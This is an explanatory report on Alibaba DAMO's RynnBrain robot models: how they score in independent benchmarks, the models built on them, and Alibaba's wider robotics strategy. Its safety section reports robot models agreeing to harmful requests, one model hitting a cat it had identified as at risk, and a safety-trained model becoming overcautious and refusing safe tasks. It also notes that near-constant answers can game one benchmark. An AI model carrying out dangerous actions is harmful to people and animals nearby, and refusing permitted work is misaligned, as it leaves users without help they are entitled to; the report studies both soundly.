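|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 71.0 | 63.0 | +10.7 | +7.9 |
| MMSI | 39.6 | 38.4 | +10.0 | +12.1 |
| RoboSpatial | 73.1 | 71.4 | +14.9 | +6.6 |
| RefSpatial-Bench | 59.2 | 46.6 | +5.8 | −1.0 |
| ERQA | 46.8 | 43.0 | +2.0 | −1.0 |
| **Average of these five** | **57.9** | **52.5** | **+8.7** | **+4.9** |
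| RynnBrain-Object | 71.2 | 71.6 | +29.4 | +22.4 |
| RynnBrain-Spatial | 59.9 | 59.0 | +24.9 | +21.5 |
| RynnBrain-Grounding | 81.6 | 74.2 | +18.8 | +5.4 |
| RynnBrain-Area | 56.2 | 56.6 | +26.2 | +23.4 |
| RynnBrain-Affordance | 90.4 | 85.3 | +7.5 | +2.7 |
| RynnBrain-Trajectory | 64.5 | 61.1 | +1.1 | +6.3 |
| **Average of DAMO's six** | **70.6** | **68.0** | **+18.0** | **+13.6** |

On the five public tests, the average gain from embodied pretraining is a little over half as large in NVIDIA's runs as in DAMO's. RynnBrain's score differs most on RefSpatial-Bench, where it is 12.6 points lower in NVIDIA's runs. DAMO had enlarged small pictures before testing, and if NVIDIA left them at their original size, that could explain much of the drop. The 2B model still gains 12 points over its base on this test, so the pretraining does improve the smaller model's pointing.

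NVIDIA's scores for its own Cosmos-Reason2-8B were also higher than DAMO's on all six parts of RynnBrain-Bench. On grounding, NVIDIA measured 72.5 and DAMO 60.0, which cuts RynnBrain-8B's lead from 22 points to less than two. The 32B version scored 76.7, so the 60.0 that DAMO listed for it in July was probably a copy of the smaller model's score.

One of NVIDIA's results for RynnBrain looks wrong too. On Where2Place, where models must identify points in free space, both RynnBrain models score 11.0, while Qwen3-VL scores 53.0 at 8B and 32.0 at 2B. DAMO trained RynnBrain on more than three million examples of marking areas, so the scoring program probably failed to parse their answers. On the 11 robotics tests that DAMO did not build, RynnBrain-8B averages 43.9 and Qwen3-VL-8B 45.3, but without Where2Place, RynnBrain-8B leads by 47.2 to 44.5.

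RynnBrain-8B lost more of Qwen3-VL's general ability than DAMO's eight tests suggested. It averages 65.8 on NVIDIA's 19 general tests, compared with 68.9 for its base model. Its score on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, falls from 32.0 to 22.8. It loses 5.5 points on OCRBench-v2, consistent with the weaker reading DAMO found on EgoTextVQA. The 2B model loses only 0.4 points on average.

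RynnBrain-8B averages 39.5 on nine tests for "smart infrastructure", a field outside its training, compared with 52.7 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Unreadable answers may again explain part of the gap, since RynnBrain-2B scores exactly zero on two of the tests.

### Judging when to help a person

A household robot also has to decide whether someone wants its help. *AIRIS* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 45 models on 8,000 questions about first-person videos of people interacting. For most questions, the model sees the video only up to the moment the question is about. If a person has just started to reach for something, the right answer may be that there is not yet enough evidence to tell what they want.

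RynnBrain 1.1-9B scored 57.6%, second among the nine specialised robot models in the main results, behind HY-Embodied-VLM-1.0 with 59.9%. RynnBrain-30B-A3B scored 54.4%. Several general models did better, including Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with 65.0% and Gemini 3.7 Flash with 72.6%. RynnBrain 1.1-9B was strongest at judging afterwards whether people had followed social norms, scoring 91.8%, the second-best result.

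It did much worse when it had to choose a complete response, getting every part right, including whether to step in and exactly what to do, in only 8.2% of cases. RynnBrain-30B-A3B had the highest score in the table on this measure, 14.7%, but eight other models all scored exactly 14.4%. This suggests that a model can score almost as high by giving much the same answer every time.

XPeng researchers used RynnBrain-8B as a comparison for their text-only model. *Athena-Brain Technical Report* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that their model beat other compact robot models in a simulated museum and supermarket. They had trained it in both environments, and the tests supplied observations as text, so the result is weak evidence about RynnBrain, which was built to work from video. Both this paper and *AIRIS* share an author's name with the RynnBrain report, so the teams may not be entirely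 independent of DAMO's.

### Models built on RynnBrain

*TacitVLA* (2026) uses RynnBrain-2B as DAMO intended, as a starting point for a robot policy. Its developers added a second network that reads the intermediate results of every RynnBrain layer and produces the robot's movements. All their policies for two sets of robot tasks, RMBench and LIBERO, start from RynnBrain, so the tests compare ways of reasoning and do not show whether Qwen3-VL would have worked as well. For driving, they started from Qwen3-VL-2B instead.

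DAMO's own follow-up, *RynnValue* (2026), adds two outputs to RynnBrain. One predicts how long a robot will take to finish its task, and the other predicts how much progress the robot made or lost between two images. In one real-robot set-up, another model proposes four possible futures with matching movements, and RynnValue ranks them. *RynnValue* also lists failure detection among its uses, which could help a planner like RynnBrain-Plan detect that the gripper has dropped a cup.

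None of these papers repeats DAMO's real-robot trials, and those that name their RynnBrain version all use a general model. The results for RynnBrain-Plan, RynnBrain-Nav and RynnBrain-CoP therefore still come only from DAMO.

### Dangerous instructions

DAMO's February report does not test whether RynnBrain would refuse or wait when an instruction is harmless in itself but the scene makes it dangerous. For example, a robot told to close a microwave would have to see in the picture that a cat is in the way of the door. The report's table of training data has no category for hazards or refusals.

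Google tested Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 on ASIMOV-2.0, a set of safety benchmarks that use text, images and video. The tasks are recognising the risk and severity of injuries, foreseeing the consequences of an action, identifying when to intervene, and pointing to objects under safety constraints. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports that the model improved on its predecessor in the first three tasks, and that a version with extra safety training achieved the best results yet in the pointing task. Google combines the model's safety reasoning with lower-level systems that prevent collisions.

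*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), which introduced ASIMOV-2.0, found that models performed differently when a danger appeared in images or video instead of text, and that small models typically did worse. Both findings matter for RynnBrain, which takes video as input and comes in sizes as small as 2 billion parameters.

There is no comparable result for RynnBrain itself, but researchers have tested two of its base models. *SafeCasa* (2026) tested whether Qwen3-VL-8B could detect unsafe behaviour in recordings of household robots. The model scored zero on both test sets, correctly flagging no unsafe cases. Two other models did far better with the same prompt, and Qwen3-VL-8B improved substantially after training on such examples.

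Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, tested Qwen3.5-2B, the base of RynnBrain 1.1-2B. A model had to choose a response, such as going ahead, refusing, asking a question or calling a person. It also had to name the risk and propose a workable next action. The table shows how often models got all of this right, for single images and for sequences of images, and how often they agreed to carry out a harmful request in the sequences:

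| Model | All correct, single images | All correct, sequences | Agreed to harmful requests, sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 61.5% | 0.0% |
| MiMo-Embodied-7B | 35.8% | 7.8% | 25.3% |
| HY-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | 33.5% | 16.9% | 60.8% |
| RoboBrain 2.0-7B | 19.6% | 9.6% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 20.8% | 7.6% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B with safety training | 44.6% | 24.6% | 0.0% |

The three specialised robot models in the table also did badly, so training a model for robots doesn't guarantee that it handles danger well. Running RynnBrain 1.1-2B on the same questions would show whether its training made it safer or less safe than Qwen3.5-2B.

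Cui and colleagues used 40,000 examples for their safety training. The training stopped Qwen3.5-2B from agreeing to harmful requests in the sequences but also made the model too cautious. In sequences where the robot could safely have gone ahead, the trained model chose another response 71.9% of the time, up from 10.5%.

General models are also better at recognising danger than at avoiding it. In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 12 such models control a simulated arm in 91 hazardous household scenes. When asked directly, ten of the models judged more than 87% of the instructions risky, but only two refused in more than 70% of the runs when controlling the arm. In one scene, GPT-6 Astra recognised that closing a microwave would endanger a cat and planned to keep clear of the animal, but still hit the cat.

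Chang and colleagues also tested VLAs, which almost never refused. Those that caused little harm were mostly unable to do the tasks, and further training on harmless demonstrations made them more capable and more harmful. If RynnBrain's plan contains a dangerous step, a VLA that receives it will probably try to carry it out, so the planner or separate safety software has to catch that step first.

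## RynnBrain in Alibaba's robotics work and China's February 2026 model releases

DAMO released RynnBrain a week before the Lunar New Year of 17 February 2026, during a three-week period in which Chinese companies released at least a dozen AI models. Only two of those models were for robots. By the end of July, Alibaba's Qwen team and its mapping unit, Amap, had also announced robot models, some of which do the same jobs as RynnBrain. The Qwen models were in trials with cloud customers by June. Web searches in English and Chinese turned up no robot maker that sells a product built on RynnBrain.

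### Three weeks of releases

| Date | Maker | Model | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 January | Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 | Coding and images |
| 10 February | Alibaba (DAMO) | RynnBrain | Robots |
| 10 February | Dexmal | DM0 | Robots |
| 10 February | Tencent | HY-1.8B-2Bit | Language, on phones |
| 11 February | Zhipu | GLM-5 | Coding and long tasks |
| 11 February | MiniMax | M2.5 | Coding and office work |
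| 11 February | iFlytek | Spark X2 | Education, healthcare, cars |
| 12 February | ByteDance | Seedance 2.0 | Video |
| 13 February | ByteDance | Seedream 5.0 Lite | Pictures |
| 13 February | ByteDance | Doubao-Seed-2.0 | Chat, coding and long tasks |
| 16 February | Alibaba (Qwen) | Qwen3.5 | Text, images and video |
| 16 February | Ant Group | Ling-2.5-1T | Language |

Most of the dates come from The Express Tribune's *Chinese AI models festoon Spring Festival a year after DeepSeek shock* (2026), a Reuters report. Those for Kimi, Doubao and Ling come from ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Rings in the Year of the Horse* (2026), and the Qwen3.5 date comes from Desmarais's *These are China's new AI models that have just been released* (2026). Outlets disagree on some dates. ChinaTalk dates GLM-5 and M2.5 a day later, and the dates given for Seedance 2.0 range from 7 to 14 February. Kuaishou's video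 model Kling 3.0 was also part of this group of releases.

DM0, the other robot model, came out on the same day as RynnBrain. The start-up Dexmal trained it on internet material and on driving, navigation and object-handling data from several kinds of robot.

Chinese technology companies treat the Lunar New Year as a launch deadline, according to ChinaTalk, because much of the country is at home and on the phone. They also remembered the previous winter, when DeepSeek's models became a worldwide sensation and surprised its rivals. Many expected DeepSeek to release its next model, V4, over the 2026 holiday, although it had announced nothing by 18 February. Zhipu and MiniMax also had new investors to impress, having listed their shares in Hong Kong in January.

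The largest companies were mainly competing for users. In Asia Society's *China 5*, Lizzi C. Lee describes the holiday as the best time of year to make an app people's default. Alibaba put 3 billion yuan (about $400 million) into coupons for people who shopped through its Qwen app, and Tencent and Baidu ran smaller campaigns. China's market regulator responded by warning about destructive competition.

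Little of this applies to RynnBrain, which has no app and is of no use without a robot or the skills to program one. It could still benefit from the attention, since robots from four Chinese companies performed at the televised New Year gala. Companies were also releasing robot models outside the holiday rush. An AI-generated summary on Caixin's page lists two from start-ups in early January, Galaxea AI's G0 Plus and Spirit AI's Spirit-v1.5.

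Alibaba released Qwen3.5 six days after RynnBrain, so RynnBrain's base model, Qwen3-VL, was no longer the company's newest. DAMO released a version of RynnBrain built on Qwen3.5 five months later.

### Three Alibaba units and an affiliate

| Maker | Tie to Alibaba | Robot models | Access for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAMO Academy | Research institute | RynnBrain, RynnEC, WorldVLA | Most models downloadable |
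| Qwen team | AI research team | Qwen-RobotManip, Qwen-RobotNav, Qwen-RobotWorld | Pilots with selected cloud customers |
| Amap | Mapping unit | ABot, a set of five models | Unclear |
| Robbyant | Part of the affiliate Ant Group | LingBot series | Public code for retraining the models |

DAMO's robotics releases before RynnBrain included RynnEC and WorldVLA. WorldVLA combines a VLA with a world model, which predicts how a scene will change. DAMO had also published RynnRCP, a "robot context protocol".

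The four groups' work overlaps a good deal. Each has a model that controls a robot's arms, and DAMO, the Qwen team and Amap each have one for navigation. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-RobotManip* reports that the Qwen team's system outperforms ABot-M0, whose name matches Amap's series, among other models in simulation. On the LIBERO tasks, ABot-M0 scored 98.6% and Qwen-RobotManip 99.1%.

### Qwen-Robot and the word "first"

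DAMO had published seven RynnBrain models four months before the Qwen team released its three robot models on 16 June 2026. *Alibaba eyes physical world with its first suite of AI models* (Chen, 2026), in the Alibaba-owned South China Morning Post, wrongly called the Qwen models the company's first suite of models for robots. The headline of Yicai's *阿里发布首个具身大模型Qwen-Robot系列* (2026) also wrongly called the series Alibaba's first embodied model of any kind.

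The confusion seems to come from shortened versions of Alibaba's wording. Its press text, reposted as Mid-East.Info's *Entering the Physical AI Era*, calls the models the first "Qwen-based" suite for robotics. Even that is doubtful, because DAMO built RynnBrain on Qwen3-VL. The body of the Yicai article makes the narrower, accurate claim that RynnBrain was the first complete embodied series in the Qwen family.

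Some coverage made the opposite mistake. The Next Web's *Alibaba unveils AI models for robots as China's focus shifts to agents* put RynnBrain at the centre of the "first suite" and described DAMO's fruit video, but named none of the three Qwen models.

Qwen-RobotManip, a VLA, is the closest counterpart to RynnBrain-VLA. Both use flow matching and an action space shared across robots, which has 80 numbers in Qwen's model and 81 in DAMO's. Unlike DAMO's model, Qwen's has a separate network for actions. It also represents gripper movement relative to the camera, so moving three centimetres to the right in the image has the same numbers on two robots even if their arms are mounted differently.

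The training data differ more. DAMO recorded its own demonstrations, while the Qwen team collected none for pretraining and assembled about 38,100 hours from public sources, according to the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026). Nearly two thirds of this is synthetic, made by software that converts first-person video of people using their hands into robot demonstrations. The software finds the tip of the thumb and a point between the tips of the index and middle fingers. Their midpoint sets the gripper's position, and the distance between them sets how wide it opens. The software then erases the person's arm, fills in the background and draws a robot arm in its place. The team repeated this for 15 two-armed robots, turning 1,933 hours of video into 24,808 hours of demonstrations.

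Much of the coverage uses the phrase "open-source data", which describes the model's training material and does not mean that the model itself is open. The technical report gives a GitHub address, but Alibaba Cloud's article about the model does not mention downloadable weights.

Qwen-RobotNav, the navigation model, completes more of the standard test routes than RynnBrain-Nav. Qwen-RobotWorld, a world model with no equivalent in RynnBrain, generates video of what will happen if a robot makes a certain movement. Developers can use it to test movements in advance or produce more training data.

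RynnBrain has no obvious place in Alibaba's plans for combining these models. In an example from the press text, someone asks a robot to check whether a green umbrella was left in a coffee shop. A general-purpose Qwen model plans the search and uses Qwen-RobotNav to navigate. DAMO designed RynnBrain for that planning role. An engineer could use it in place of the general-purpose Qwen model, but Alibaba has published no test of which planner works better.

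### First place with 45%

RoboChallenge is a public ranking based on trials with real robots. Its Table30 test uses four kinds of robot and has 30 tasks, including turning a tap and plugging in a network cable. In the generalist track, two versions of Qwen-RobotManip held the top two places at the June launch, and the better one completed 45% of its trials.

Alibaba Cloud puts the lead over third place at 20%. The technical report specifies that this is a relative improvement, which means that the third-placed model succeeded in about 37.5% of trials:

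45 ÷ 1.2 = 37.5

The lead is about 7.5 percentage points. On the 12 tasks that mainly involve picking up and placing objects, Qwen-RobotManip succeeded 63.3% of the time, and Dexmal's DM0 was next with 48.3%. On eight tasks that need two arms working closely together, the Qwen model succeeded 40% of the time, about twice pi-0.5's 21.2%.

RynnBrain-VLA's 87% in July can't be compared with the 45% figure, because DAMO chose the three tasks itself and trained a separate policy for each. Entering RynnBrain-VLA in RoboChallenge would show how it does on tasks that someone else chose.

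### ABot and LingBot

Amap, which makes one of China's main map apps, announced an upgrade of ABot on 22 July 2026. ABot is a set of five models meant to work as one system. *Alibaba unit says 5-in-1 AI gives robots unified brain, body* (Cao, 2026) reports that the navigation model, ABot-N1, succeeds in 92.9% of outdoor trials using ordinary cameras and a basic road network, so it does not need costly high-definition maps. ABot-M0.5 lets a robot grasp things while walking. Judging by its name, ABot-ER is the reasoning model, since Google also uses "ER" for embodied reasoning. That would make it the closest of the five to RynnBrain.

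Outdoor navigation suits Amap, a map company, and complements RynnBrain-Nav, which DAMO trained on indoor routes. Amap argues that the industry's models work in isolation, without sharing data or experience, a criticism that also applies to the robot models from Alibaba's own units.

Robbyant belongs to Ant Group, Alibaba's financial technology affiliate. It released its LingBot models for spatial perception, video generation and robot control in January 2026, and a second version in July. Robbyant took the opposite approach to the Qwen team on data. Wu (2026) reports in *What if robots could share the same brain?* that Robbyant collected 90,000 hours of recordings from real robots and kept 50,000 for training. The recordings come from 17 brands of robot.

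Robbyant sells models and tools to robot makers, and complete systems to businesses. In August its partner Leju, a robot maker, retrained Robbyant's LingBot-VLA 2.0 on recordings from Leju's own humanoid robots and launched the result as KUAVO-VLA-1.0.

### Why Alibaba gives RynnBrain away

Huang says DAMO wants RynnBrain to become the robot industry's base, and expects developers around the world to use it as a "brain template". If many robot makers adopt DAMO's format for points, boxes and plans, later DAMO models will fit their robots with little extra work.

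Alibaba is probably giving up little in sales. Huang cites estimates by the research firm IDC that companies shipped almost 18,000 humanoid robots in 2025, for about $440 million. If software made up a tenth of that, the world market for humanoid software would be $44 million a year, about a ninth of what Alibaba spent on New Year coupons.

Cloud computing is a much bigger business. In 2025, Alibaba committed 380 billion yuan to cloud and AI over three years, and it presents itself as the only company in China that covers everything from chips to applications. A free model can bring in customers for its paid products. A robot maker that retrains RynnBrain needs rented processors, and the 122B model needs a server even to run. But the smaller models run on a robot's own computer, and their users don't have to rent anything from Alibaba.

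*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) argues more broadly that free base models let robotics teams skip the most expensive training and start experimenting sooner. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, built a robot model on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Luong, an analyst at the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to the US Congress, also cites the Chinese scholars Wang Zhe and Xue Lan, who think that open models spread the cost of development and let companies try more approaches. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* likewise calls open collaboration mutually beneficial, though Hugging Face's business is hosting open models.

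The Star's *Alibaba pushes into robotics AI with open-source ‘RynnBrain’* (2026), a Bloomberg report, suggests that the open-source strategy could erode the West's lead because developers everywhere would help improve the technology. NVIDIA had already published the weights of Cosmos-Reason2, although the report describes open models for robots as mainly the work of universities until then.

Luong also expects robots and factories running open models to produce data that nobody can collect from the internet, which will lead to better models. This argument fits RynnBrain less well, because a company that runs it on its own robots owns the recordings, and the licence does not require the company to share them with DAMO. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, wrote in 2025 that China's good data was "fragmented and scattered", and free models alone do not change that. Alibaba may learn more from its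 cloud pilots with the Qwen models, where it works directly with the customers.

Companies may also struggle to make money from open models. Zhipu and MiniMax both publish them, and according to Fortune (2026), Zhipu lost $680 million in 2025 on revenue of about $105 million, while MiniMax had an adjusted loss of $250 million on revenue of $79 million. Much of the spending went on research, which closed models also require, and Alibaba can fund RynnBrain from its other businesses. But companies tend to keep models closed when they think they can charge for them. ByteDance and Kuaishou keep their best video models closed, as ChinaTalk points out, and Alibaba does the same with its language model Qwen3.7-Max.

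Other sceptics doubt the products more than the strategy. The Next Web warns that there is usually a wide gap between a controlled robot demonstration and a reliable machine, and notes that Alibaba has not disclosed prices or customers. In February, ChinaTalk thought it was too early to tell how RynnBrain would perform outside controlled settings.

### What Chinese policy favours

Luong traces China's support for open and widely used AI through official plans. The 2017 AI development plan called for AI in manufacturing, healthcare, transport and public administration, and encouraged open-source platforms. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the "AI+ Initiative", which made widespread adoption the main aim and set targets for areas including science, industry and public services. The draft of the 15th Five-Year Plan also backs open development.

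These plans cover the places where robots would work, though none is specifically about robots. Bloomberg reports that the Chinese government treats robotics, including humanoids, as a key part of its strategy for physical AI. The local governments of Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou, where Alibaba is based, have each invested millions in open-source AI. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by up to half.

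The government also treats data as an economic resource. The Communist Party's Central Committee named it a factor of production in 2020, alongside land, labour, capital and technology. Since 2023, accounting rules have let companies list qualifying data on their balance sheets. A robot maker's recordings may now count as an asset, which could discourage the company from sharing data that would benefit open robot models.

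Around the New Year, Premier Li Qiang called for the "scaled and commercialized application" of AI. RynnBrain fits the policy of openness well, but it has yet to show the commercial results Li asked for.

### Commercial use

Searches found no product built on RynnBrain, though a robot maker could use the model without announcing it. The closest thing to commercial use is Featherless's online service for RynnBrain-8B. DAMO's own robot trials were research, and *RynnBrain 1.1* reports no sales or customers.
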